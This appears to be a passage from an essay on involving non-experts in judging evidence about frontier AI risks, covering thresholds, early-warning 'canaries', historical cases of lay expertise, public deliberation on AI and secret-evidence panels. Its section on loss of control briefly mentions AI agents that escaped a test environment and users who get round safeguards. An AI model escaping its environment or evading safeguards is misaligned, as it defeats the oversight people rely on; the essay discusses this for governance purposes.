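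Funtowicz and Ravetz would involve the extended peer community, and in their account values "are not presupposed but are made explicit". For a threshold, this would mean stating the assumed costs openly and letting virologists, patients and people exposed to an attack dispute them. But Funtowicz and Ravetz do not explain how to combine the answers into one rule. If some participants put C/H at 1% and others at 10%, using the most cautious figure would require safeguards at a 4% probability of danger, while a majority vote might not.

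### Does participation blur the line?

A threshold is useful partly because people commit to it before they know the results. If every affected group can reargue it after each test, so can a company with a release date to meet, and the company will usually have more staff to argue its case. This is a serious objection to opening up the decision at the last stage.

This argument is weaker against letting outsiders participate at the start. They could help choose C/H and the wording of a threshold in the planning stage that Ziosi and colleagues describe, and both would then stay fixed for the next release. Outsiders could still dispute the quality of a test when the results came in, since showing that a test was poor does not change the threshold.

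The objection also assumes that the threshold is now fixed, but Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 between models. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the policy the company adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. The same overhaul dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Some flexibility is justified, because models reach the top of old tests and threats change. But when a company rewrites a threshold, it could at least apply the old and new wordings to the same model and publish both results, so that readers can see whether the change altered a decision.

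### Early-warning signs

Intermediate warning levels are one way to get more notice before a model crosses a threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic introduced protective measures for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in response to both weapons thresholds, although it judged that the model had met only the lower one. Anthropic was therefore already making decisions about capabilities that fell between the two thresholds. The paper proposes keeping the thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels for the removal of particular bottlenecks, which would suit the five-step example above.

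Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, had earlier proposed a general method for finding such signs and linked it to democratic discussion. They call the signs "canaries", after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. The method has three steps:

1. Experts from several fields identify milestones on the way to a major change in AI. It is best to ask them about what they know directly, so machine-learning researchers describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists describe human abilities that machines lack.
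2. The experts draw a diagram of the milestones, with an arrow from A to B if progress on A would allow progress on B.
3. The milestones with arrows to many others become the canaries.

For biological weapons, an early warning sign might be a model's ability to judge which ideas are new and workable. Anthropic lists the lack of this ability as a weakness of Mythos 5.2, and an improvement could make the model's existing strengths in literature review and computation much more dangerous. A panel would have to check whether gaining this ability would really increase the danger in the way experts expect.

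Cremer and Whittlestone want canaries to give the public time to discuss a development before it arrives, through citizens' juries, deliberative polls or exercises with imagined scenarios. They argue that people without technical training often learn enough to contribute usefully, and they distinguish real participation from consultations that only legitimize what developers have already decided. But experts would still choose the milestones before the public was involved, and Funtowicz and Ravetz would probably want the public involved earlier.

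The authors call their method a prototype, and it depends on abilities arriving in sequence with enough time between them. If one training run produced the canary and the dangerous ability together, there would be no warning. Even if there were a warning, it might be too short. At METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that AI agents can complete would roughly triple while a citizens' jury deliberated for six months. The jury would do better to meet before the canary appears and agree on what should happen when it does.

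## The case for admitting non-experts as peers

Funtowicz and Ravetz want everyone with a stake in an issue, expert or not, to help judge the evidence on it. Three arguments for such an extended peer community are common: affected people have a right to a say, they know things that experts do not, and they accept decisions more readily if they helped make them. The arguments have different premises and would justify admitting different people.

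### Rights, knowledge and acceptance

The argument from rights is that people who may suffer serious harm from a decision have a right to a say in it, that releasing a frontier AI model could do such harm to people outside the company, and that judging the evidence is part of making the decision. The last premise concerns how much evidence is enough, which depends on how much harm an error would do. A right to a say does not make people good judges of whether a test was sound.

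The argument from knowledge has three premises: that affected people know relevant facts that experts lack, that experts would not learn those facts in time on their own, and that the facts would improve the evidence more than any errors these people introduce would weaken it. All three concern the quality of evidence, and they may hold in some cases but not in others.

The argument from acceptance assumes that a policy will fail without the cooperation of the people it affects, that they cooperate more readily with decisions they helped to make, and that the added cooperation is worth the extra time it takes to involve them. None of these assumptions concerns the quality of evidence, since people can willingly accept a decision based on a bad test.

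Funtowicz and Ravetz rely mainly on the argument from knowledge, claiming that wider participation makes science better at dealing with global environmental problems. They deny that they are arguing from "a generalized wish for the greatest possible extension of democracy". But they also use the other two arguments. They appeal to rights when they ask whether people with AIDS should have to depend entirely on the dedication of researchers, manufacturers and regulators, and to acceptance when they warn that plans for rising seas need public agreement.

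Funtowicz and Ravetz also give a reason to admit non-experts who have no special knowledge. People who live with a hazard have "a more pressing concern with the quality of official reassurances" than anyone else, so they may check those reassurances more closely. This is plausible, but a strong motive to look for errors does not make someone good at finding them. Funtowicz and Ravetz admit that some campaigners ignore any evidence that weakens their case.

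### Extended facts and Lyme disease

Outsiders bring what Funtowicz and Ravetz call extended facts, such as anecdotes, informal surveys and official information published unofficially. In *Democratizing Science in an Age of Uncertainty*, Ravetz (2016) adds leaked documents and "housewives' epidemiology". His examples are Love Canal in New York State and Flint, Michigan, where residents said they were exposed to pollution while experts reassured them.

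Extended facts vary in quality as much as other facts do. A leaked log of an AI test may be a direct record of what the model did, while a second-hand story about the same test may be little better than a rumour. A pedigree matrix could score both, and neither should gain or lose points just for coming from outside formal research.

Lyme disease is the 1993 paper's "classic case" of citizens doing research that established institutions had not done. Local people noticed a pattern in vague symptoms, which turned out to come from an unknown disease carried by ticks. They knew that many of their neighbours had similar complaints, which a doctor who saw only a few patients could easily miss. They did not know the cause, which professional researchers had to find.

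Funtowicz and Ravetz give the case only one sentence, but it illustrates the argument from knowledge well. The residents contributed by showing that there was something to investigate.

### Sheep farmers in Cumbria

After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, heavy rain deposited radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England and other upland parts of the United Kingdom. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) describes what followed. Government tests found lamb with 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. On 20 June, the agriculture ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks. Restrictions eventually covered about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep across the country.

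A three-week ban seemed long enough. Lambs lose about half their caesium every 12 days, so an animal at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram would fall to about 450 in that time if it took in no more. Scientists expected, based on research on lowland clay, that the caesium would become fixed in the soil, where new grass could not absorb it. But the upland soils were acidic and rich in organic matter, so caesium kept passing into the grass and the sheep. In July, the government made the ban indefinite, and the last restrictions ended only in 2012.

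In Nisbet's account, the farmers knew that hill farms had too little good pasture to hold lambs back for weeks, and that the animals would lose condition and value. They also knew the right moment to sell depended on prices, disease, the state of the grass and the need for cash. Official advice to sell later ignored all of this. The case is known as one in which farmers knew better than scientists, but the knowledge Nisbet describes was about farming rather than soil chemistry.

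The farmers also distrusted the officials' certainty, since their own work had taught them to expect surprises. Some asked whether the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site instead of Chernobyl. Nobody had measured radioactivity in those uplands before the accident, so officials had no earlier readings to answer them with. The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed farmers in the area, concluded in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) that people's trust in scientific advice depends on the social relationships and identities they feel it affects.

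In August 1986, the government responded to overgrazing by letting farmers move and sell sheep that were over the limit. These sheep were marked with paint and could not be slaughtered until they passed a later test. Farmers helped the monitoring teams and discussed the readings with them. They came to trust local scientists who were open about uncertainty, but not the ministry. In 1997, hill farmers and their unions joined a review of alternatives to the controls, such as giving sheep a compound that reduces caesium absorption. Farmers or other parties rejected many of the options, some because they would damage the lamb's image as a natural product.

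The restrictions ended after experts re-estimated the radiation dose to people who ate the most lamb. It was at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, well below the usual reference level of 1. Farmers had kept asking how long the controls would last and had discussed the findings at a workshop, but specialists made the estimate. Cumbria is therefore good evidence that outsiders can show why a policy will not work in practice and that taking part in measurements can build trust, but weaker evidence that outsiders improve risk estimates.

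### AIDS activists and drug trials

*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how US activists gained influence over the clinical trials of AIDS drugs. Many researchers wanted "clean" data from similar patients who had taken no other medicines. The activists knew how patients reacted to such rules. Some patients lied to get into a trial or secretly took other drugs during it, and some trials offered treatment so unattractive that they could not recruit enough people. One activist, Terry Sutton, could not join a trial of a drug that might have saved his sight because he had already taken another drug for the same condition. His roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for a future trial.

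This mattered for the quality of the evidence. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate from 40% to 20%, but half the control group secretly takes it. The control group's death rate falls to 30%, and the drug's apparent benefit shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10. A researcher who knew only the trial's written rules would not see why.

The activists needed more than this experience. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, listed the scientific words he had to learn, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other activists. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first talk to researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but Richman later considered Harrington an important contributor. The activists also had allies within medicine. In 1983, Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials, had already distinguished "pragmatic"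 trials, which reflect the messy conditions of ordinary treatment, from "fastidious" ones with uniform patients.

Activists eventually became full voting members of the National Institutes of Health committees that oversee AIDS drug development. They also pressed for trials to include all the groups affected by the disease, because access to new drugs should be fair and results from middle-class white men might not apply to everyone else.

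The activists' success also depended on protest and on researchers' need for patients who would enrol and follow the rules. More than 1,000 people protested at the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration in 1988, and as many at the National Institutes of Health in 1990. It was also unclear whom the activists spoke for, since the leading ones were mostly well-educated white men. One later said, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists."

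### The problem of extension

The Cumbrian farmers and the AIDS activists were small groups with unusual experience. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) argue that such cases support a narrower conclusion than many people draw. They consider "lay expertise" a contradiction in terms and call the farmers experts without certificates. The farmers should have had a place among the specialists, but their case doesn't justify admitting the public as a whole. Collins and Evans call the question of how widely to extend participation the "problem of extension".

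They separate expertise from rights with a thought experiment in which London financiers buy the Cumbrian farms just before the Chernobyl accident and keep the farmers on as managers. The financiers gain most of the owners' rights, but the farmers keep all the knowledge of sheep. The financiers would now qualify as peers under the argument from rights, while only the farmers would still qualify under the argument from knowledge.

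Collins and Evans would have the public judge less in some cases. In 1984, Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask for spent nuclear fuel, in front of spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman presented this as proof that the flasks were safe. Other experts pointed out that there were no rails beyond the point of impact and no wheels on the wagon carrying the flask, and that the crash could have been worse with either in place. Viewers could not have known that these details mattered. A filmed demonstration of an AI model refusing a dangerous request could mislead in the same way.

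Collins and Evans also give little weight to credentials. They think scientists have no special authority outside their own specialisms, so a celebrated AI researcher would have no more authority than an ordinary citizen on how hard it is to grow a virus.

They also distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to add to a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to talk usefully with the people in it. Two groups can combine their knowledge even if only one has learned to talk to the other. A network administrator can therefore help AI evaluators without studying machine learning, if the evaluators learn enough about networks.

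Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?*, disputes the premise that the public wants admission to the experts' debate. He argues that when people reject expert advice, they often disagree with the experts about which questions matter. If officials label a new technology a "risk issue", they assume people care only about risk, and anyone who still objects looks ignorant of the science. Collins and Evans would leave such matters to political institutions, but Wynne answers that in practice officials settle them inside the scientific work and present the result as pure science.

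Supporters and critics of admitting non-experts are right about different tasks. Judging whether an evaluation drew out a model's full ability takes relevant experience that most people lack. Choosing which harms to evaluate doesn't require that experience, and a developer that consults only specialists may produce excellent evidence on a question few others were asking. The tasks overlap in borderline grading decisions, which depend partly on values, but the overlap is small enough for the division to be useful.

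### Community or review

Saltelli complains that many people translate "extended peer community" as "extended peer review". A review implies a hierarchy, in which someone requests the review and receives the result. It also usually implies a hope for consensus. Members of a community can raise their own questions and continue to disagree. By this standard, the tests that AI developers invite outside organisations to run are extended review, even when the testers are independent and thorough.

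The original paper makes this distinction less clearly, since Funtowicz and Ravetz compare affected people to the referees of a scientific paper. But their community also sets the problems, which referees do not do. The 1997 talks with hill farmers were closer to a review, because radiation experts started them to find alternatives to the existing controls. The AIDS activists came closer to being a community once they had votes on the committees that oversaw the research. *Post-Normal Science and Citizen Science* (De Marchi and Funtowicz, 2026) describes an environmental health study in which citizens and professionals worked together throughout the research.

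A community without anyone in charge is also easier to capture. Saltelli gives the example of ethicists who were isolated at a discussion of AI ethics because industry representatives dominated the room. Anyone convening such a group has to limit the seats for people with money at stake, which brings back some of the hierarchy Saltelli dislikes.

### Local knowledge about AI

Several groups are likely to know things about AI risks that developers' own evaluators do not.

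| Group | What they may know | Risks it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity laboratory staff | Which steps defeat beginners, how people obtain materials, where safety rules fail in practice | Biological weapons and accidents |
| Network defenders | Which attacks succeed on real systems and how long repairs take | AI-enabled hacking |
| Affected workers | Which tasks AI has taken over and which of its mistakes people quietly correct | Job losses and failures in services |
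| Heavy users | How models behave over months of use and how people get round safeguards | Misuse, unreliable advice and dependence |
| Whistleblowers | What a company found, left out or decided not to test | Any risk on which the company holds the evidence |

Many of these people are qualified in their own fields and are outsiders only to AI evaluation. A laboratory technician could tell a grader which of a model's errors would stop a novice and which the novice would soon correct. A hospital's network staff may have records that show whether AI played a part in a breach, which Japan's national count of breaches could not show. Heavy users resemble what Collins and Evans call "lead users", customers so skilled that computer companies consult them.

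Whistleblowers are a special case because their knowledge comes from access, and someone else could verify it by seeing the same documents. They also choose what to reveal, so a genuine leaked test result may still give a false picture if the leaker held back others. Not everyone can share what they know openly. For example, a public account of the step at which most would-be weapon makers fail would be dangerous.

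The argument from knowledge is strong for hacking, because defenders deal with attacks every day. It is weaker for biological weapons made with AI, because laboratory staff know the work but probably don't know the attackers. Both groups' knowledge can go out of date. A defender who assumes that next year's attacks will resemble this year's could repeat the mistake of the scientists who applied results from lowland clay to hill soils.

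### Loss of control over AI

In a loss of control, AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them. A large-scale, permanent loss of control would be unprecedented, so nobody has experience of it comparable to the farmers' years on the hills. The argument for admitting non-experts because of what they know therefore fails for the event itself.

The case for admitting non-experts still applies to some of the steps that could lead to harm. The people who investigated OpenAI's escaped agents have studied how models get out of a test environment. Operators of data centres and power networks know what they could switch off in an emergency, how long it would take and what else would stop working. Anyone whose safety case assumes that people could simply turn a system off should consult these operators first.

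AI researchers lack experience of the event too, since they know today's models but not systems far more capable than people. This weakens the case for leaving the judgement to them alone. Some opinions are still better than others, because someone who understands how developers train models can still find flaws in an argument about future ones. Collins and Evans reach a similar conclusion about "historical sciences", which study unique courses of events such as global warming. In their view, specialists in these fields are unlikely to agree in the foreseeable future, so political and social interests have an especially prominent role.

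Outsiders can also judge an expert without mastering the subject, an ability Collins and Evans call discrimination. A member of the public can notice that a company has contradicted itself, has a poor record or offers suspiciously convenient reassurance. That may be enough to show whom to distrust, but it isn't enough to estimate how large the risk is.

A loss of control could harm everyone, so under the argument from rights everyone is entitled to a say. The argument therefore does not help an organiser decide whom to invite, and it leads instead to elections, surveys or panels chosen by lot. These methods are suitable because people can delegate their right to a say. Collins and Evans point out that skill cannot be delegated in this way.

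Public acceptance matters less for frontier AI than for rising seas. Moving a city requires everyone who lives there to cooperate, while slowing frontier AI development mainly requires a few companies and governments to do so. Voters would still have to tolerate the drawbacks of a long delay. But their agreement does not protect against a mistaken estimate of the risk, and they could not reverse their decision after a permanent loss of control.

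### Who can speak for future people?

Funtowicz and Ravetz count future generations as stakeholders, and want decision-makers to take account of people who care passionately about those who "cannot plead or vote". They do not explain who may speak for future generations. Unlike a lawyer's absent client, future people cannot instruct or dismiss a representative, so anyone who claims to represent them is even less accountable to them than the AIDS activists were to patients.

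Two sincere representatives of future generations could also want opposite things. One might urge caution because extinction would prevent those generations from existing, and another might urge speed because delay would postpone cures they would want. Philosophers also disagree about whether never being born harms anyone.

A representative of future people would be most justified in speaking for interests that almost any future person would share, such as keeping the power to correct earlier mistakes. Letting the representative question developers and demand written answers would be reasonable. A vote is harder to justify, because nobody could check whether it reflected the wishes of future people or only those of the representative.

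## What wider review of AI has achieved so far

Since 2023, AI companies, universities and governments have asked several thousand people beyond the usual experts for their views on AI. Most of these projects were about what people want from AI, but Funtowicz and Ravetz meant their extended peer community to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

### Polls, assemblies and company forums

Several organisers used a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains, organisers first poll a random, representative sample of the public. The participants then read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. A second poll measures how far the participants' views have moved. A citizens' assembly usually has fewer members and more time, and it writes recommendations.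 According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), the larger assemblies bring together about 100 people for about 20 days.

| Project | Participants | Task | Change in views | Decision that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 US adults, in a sample meant to represent the public | Propose and vote on principles for a chatbot | No before-and-after measure | Anthropic trained a research model on the principles and later adopted one of them |
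| OpenAI's collective alignment project, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English | Rank a model's possible answers | No before-and-after measure | OpenAI changed some of its rules for model behaviour |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | 503 people, in representative samples of the US and India | Say how AI agents should work and what limits they need | Open to riskier uses if safeguards applied | None reported |
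| Swiss citizens' assembly, November 2025 | 40 people, picked by weighted lottery from 177 volunteers | Write proposals for politicians and society | More favourable to AI on average | None binding |
| Harvard public event, reported in 2026 | People who chose to attend | Estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe | Median rose from 50% to 70% | None sought |

Anthropic ran its experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes it as an attempt to draft a constitution, or set of principles for AI, that reflected the public's values. Participants proposed more than 1,100 statements and voted on them about 38,000 times. Roughly half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. A model trained on the public's version showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes than one trained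 on Anthropic's, and did about as well at language and mathematics. In 2024, Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from the project to the constitution for its Claude models.

OpenAI's project, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), had a more direct effect on a company's rules. Each participant ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, without reading the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes these disagreements suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility.

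The 80% figure probably overstates how well the Spec matches people's views. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, so it may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec's wording. The company also chose the prompts and did not ask participants whether the final changes were what they had meant.

In a related project, members of the public ranked AI risks. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* reports that their top priority was to avoid overreliance on AI systems that neither the public nor researchers fully understand. Six participants later discussed their concerns with OpenAI. The top priority is a good example of what non-experts can add, because overreliance builds up slowly and the companies' thresholds for weapons or automated research do not cover it.

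The Industry-Wide Forum had six corporate sponsors, including Meta and Microsoft but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* says academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing material for balance and accuracy. Participants liked agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of using agents for medical and financial tasks, but were more open to it if the agent had to ask for approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people in both countries wanted agents to ask about their cultural preferences instead of guessing from their location or language. Neither account names a product or policy that a sponsor changed as a result.

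In October 2025, the same Stanford group ran a deliberative poll with a stronger design. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on automated decisions in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. The organisers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people to help separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news. However, the law covers predictive algorithms, not the general-purpose models at issue in frontier AI.

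*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) found that opinions shifted significantly on some questions but not on others after deliberation at an earlier forum sponsored by Meta. This is mildly reassuring, because participants who simply absorbed what the organisers told them would probably have changed their views on most questions.

The Swiss assembly shows how hard it is to recruit a representative group, even with a careful lottery. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland and received 734 replies. Graduates made up 44% of those who replied and 49% of those willing to give up four days, while the share of people on the political right fell from 11% to 7% between the same two groups. The lottery corrected some of this imbalance, reducing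 the share of graduates to 37.5%. But it could not correct for the reasons nine in ten people did not reply, which may well include a lack of interest in AI.

The 40 members wrote 20 proposals. They called for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit compliance with ethical standards, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted citizens to help politicians and experts assess how well a national AI strategy was working. This role is closer to that of an extended peer community than the one the organisers had given the members. The EPFL AI Center, based at a Swiss technical university, calls the proposals a working basis for later debate.

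### Preferences and evidence

Of the five projects in the table, only the Harvard event asked people for a judgement of fact. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, after a talk and a two-sided conversation, the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose by 20 percentage points. Those who had known least about the subject beforehand changed their views the most, and 96% of respondents afterwards agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

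The result is hard to interpret as a judgement of evidence. People who attend an evening event on AI risk are not typical, and their starting median of 50% was ten times the figure AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey, although the questions differed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, specialists and forecasters argued for weeks and hardly changed their estimates. The Harvard audience may have learned a great deal in one evening, or they may have responded to persuasive speakers. An organiser could test this by having speakers with the opposite view present the same facts to a second group. If that group's estimate fell by 20 points, neither group's estimate would deserve much weight.

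Deliberative polls come somewhat closer to what Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted, because participants can question competing experts and often know more at the end. But the final questionnaire usually covers which policies they support. Someone can favour human approval of an AI agent's purchases without having a view on whether the agent was tested properly.

A further difficulty is that Marcel Salathé, who introduced the Swiss assembly's members to AI, is from the EPFL AI Center, which also organised the assembly. Members rated its neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which is good evidence that they felt fairly treated but weaker evidence that the briefing was balanced, because beginners cannot easily notice what a speaker leaves out. The outside checks on the Industry-Wide Forum's briefing material were a better protection against an unbalanced briefing.

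Judging evidence would require a different kind of meeting. A panel might receive a developer's claim that a model is below a threshold, question the testers and at least one informed critic, and then say whether the evidence is good enough for a release and what is missing. A jury in Brussels, described in *Deliberating the Algorithmic Future*, at least considered a particular system, an AI that would distribute electricity during partial power cuts. Residents know things relevant to that decision, such as who on their street depends on medical equipment. But the jury deliberated mainly on ethics, not on test results.

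These projects suggest that companies will sometimes change how a chatbot behaves in response to public preferences, at least when the change is easy and they keep the final say. None of the projects gave non-experts evidence on dangerous capabilities to examine, so it is still unknown whether they would improve that evidence.

Some politicians and researchers want to go further. In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call for a permanent one in the United Kingdom. Unlike a group that meets for four days, a permanent assembly could build up experience from one model to the next, but it would also give companies a fixed group of people to try to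 persuade.

### The EU's expert group

Saltelli's example of the isolated ethicists closely matches an account by the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger. In 2018, the European Commission appointed Metzinger to its 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which it asked to write ethics guidelines. In an April 2019 article for the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, he counted only four ethicists in the group and called the outcome "ethics washing".

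Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning specialist at the retailer Zalando, had the task of drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. By Metzinger's account, the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, gently asked whether they could remove the phrase "non-negotiable". Many industry representatives, along with other members who wanted a "positive vision", then insisted on dropping "red lines" as well. The published guidelines discussed such uses as "critical concerns".

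The Commission had reasons to regard the process as fair. It recruited the members through an open call and wanted a mix of people from universities, civil society and industry. The group published a draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments. The Commission presented the guidelines as a first version for organisations to try out, not as a substitute for law. Even Metzinger, who was not proud of the compromise, thought the guidelines were the best document of their kind in the world.

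The other 48 members included academics and consumer and civil-rights advocates, so the count of four ethicists does not show that industry had a majority. The change of wording is better evidence of capture, but the account of who pressed for it comes from one disappointed participant. Published minutes recording who asked for each change would have made the claim much easier to check.

One of the red lines later became law in part. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some forms of social scoring. It does not ban autonomous weapons, because it excludes military uses. Industry's influence over an advisory group evidently did not bind later legislators, though it may have delayed the ban by several years.

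### Amodio on the AI Act

In 2025, Amodio, a professor of comparative law, used post-normal science to criticise the EU AI Act in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*. Amodio's two main criticisms are that the Act assumes regulators can know the risks in advance and that it leaves important value judgements to technical standards that industry largely writes.

The criticism about knowable risks starts from the Act's four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Act's main risk-management duties apply to uses that lawmakers have already listed as high-risk, and cover "known and reasonably foreseeable risks". A system that becomes dangerous through misuse or gradual extension to new purposes can fall outside these duties. Amodio concludes that the Act applies rules for static products to a technology that keeps changing, and considers the list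 of banned uses its only clearly precautionary part.

The charge about standards is more about procedure. The Act requires qualities such as robustness and transparency, but two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, work out what these mean in practice. A company that follows the finished standards gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators treat it as having complied with the law. Anyone can in principle take part through national organisations, and the committee on AI has a group devoted to inclusiveness. But large companies can pay staff to attend for years, while consumer groups and trade unions often lack the time, money and technical knowledge. Amodio also points out that the Commission took steps to limit the influence of non-EU companies, and doubts that it put as much effort into limiting the influence of industry in general.

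Amodio prefers two UNESCO methods. The Readiness Assessment Methodology helps a country examine its laws, institutions and skills. A steering committee with members from government, business, universities and civil society oversees the work. The first pilot group had 50 countries. The Ethical Impact Assessment examines a particular AI system and involves people the system could affect. Amodio values it partly because people can use it to consider whether a system should be deployed at all, whereas a conformity assessment mainly checks whether the system meets the requirements.

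These methods are more open than a standards committee, but the two are not directly comparable. A readiness assessment evaluates a country, so it reveals little about whether a particular model can help someone make a virus. UNESCO also cannot fine a company or keep its product off the market. Amodio illustrates the impact assessment with cases it might catch, such as a biased hiring algorithm, but gives no example of a deployment it stopped. An open process with no power over the decision may attract less industry pressure because companies have less to gain from controlling it.

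### Drafting the code of practice

For frontier models, the Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a better test of Amodio's argument, because it covers the models themselves. It is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet their legal duties. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting from September 2024, and the final version appeared on 10 July 2025.

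The Commission appointed independent experts, many of them academics, to chair four working groups and write the text, rather than giving the work to a standards body. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations, including developers, researchers, civil society groups and rights holders, took part and could comment on three drafts. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The Commission could justify these by saying that developers would have to carry out the measures and knew what was feasible.

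According to Amodio, a broad coalition of civil society organisations complained that industry kept substantial influence over the text. It argued that the third draft greatly weakened the treatment of systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models) by shifting responsibility away from model developers and making important categories of risk optional.

The final text addresses part of this criticism. It names four systemic risks that developers of such models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also requires them to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. This duty to search weakens Amodio's first charge, since lawmakers who thought they knew every risk would have had no reason to include it. But each developer searches its own models and has little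 incentive to find a new risk that would delay a release.

The second charge is stronger. The count of a thousand participants suggests an extended peer community but doesn't show whose comments changed the text. If 900 participants sent written remarks while a few developers met the chairs in person, the developers could easily have had more effect than everyone else together. The coalition's letter does not prove that they did, because a change that suited industry may also have had good technical reasons. A public record linking each important change to the comments behind it would let outsiders judge, and would have been just as useful for the expert group in 2019.

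### Secret evidence

Even an independent panel could not see everything. A full record of a biological evaluation might include the protocol a model wrote, the errors experts found in it and their corrections. Publishing that record would help the people the test is meant to guard against. The same is true of an unpatched software flaw found by a model. Navaie's disclosure ladder allows for such material, but the check is only meaningful if someone outside the company reads it.

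Vetted access lets a few trusted outsiders see the evidence in full. Anthropic, like OpenAI, pledged in September 2026 to treat independent evaluators much like employees. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, object that evaluators cannot reassure a rival company or government if the companies engage them and define the thresholds they apply. A public body could choose the evaluators instead.

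In some British national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees secret evidence on behalf of someone who may not see it. The advocate can challenge the evidence, but after reading it generally cannot discuss the case with that person without permission. An AI evaluator acting for hospital patients would face the same restriction. The evaluator could read the attack a model had devised but could not ask hospital staff whether it would work on their equipment. The review would then lose some of the local knowledge that outsiders were brought in to provide.

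Redacted reports reach many more people. In December 2011, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that two papers on bird flu leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The researchers had made the virus spread through the air between ferrets. The plan was to give the full methods only to scientists who needed them, but there was no workable way to do this. In March 2012, the board supported publication of revised versions, and both papers appeared in full that year. The episode shows that a redaction policy needs a separate way to share the missing details, which somebody has to set up before the first hard case.

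Readers of a redacted report cannot tell whether the missing text is dangerous or merely embarrassing. An independent reviewer who has seen the original can confirm that each omission was necessary. Much of the information that matters for pedigree is safe to publish. The number of testers, the hours they worked, how they chose the tasks and how much they disagreed would help an attacker very little.

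The most ambitious option is a panel of ordinary people sworn to secrecy, similar to a US federal grand jury. A grand jury has 16 to 23 citizens, who hear evidence in private and decide whether to charge someone with a serious crime. Jurors must keep the proceedings secret, and at least 12 must agree to bring a charge. A panel on AI could read the unredacted test record, question the testers and publish its answers to a few fixed questions, such as whether the testers had tried hard enough. An independent technical adviser would explain the material, and dissenting members could publish their reasons after a security check.

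Grand juries also show how such a panel could fail. Prosecutors decide most of what the jurors hear, and jurors rarely refuse to indict. A panel that saw only what a developer selected might approve nearly every release. It would need the power to demand documents and to hear from critics, including former employees.

Secrecy also limits the size of the panel. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of leaking something dangerous, independently of the others. With 12 members, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. With the 100 members of a large citizens' assembly, it is about 63%. A larger panel can represent the public better, but it is less suitable for reading a weapons protocol. A large assembly could instead decide which questions the small panel must answer, since that requires no secret material.

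The public would still have to trust a sworn panel whose members cannot fully explain their conclusion. This is a drawback, but a smaller one than trusting the company alone, provided the members are independent of the company.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

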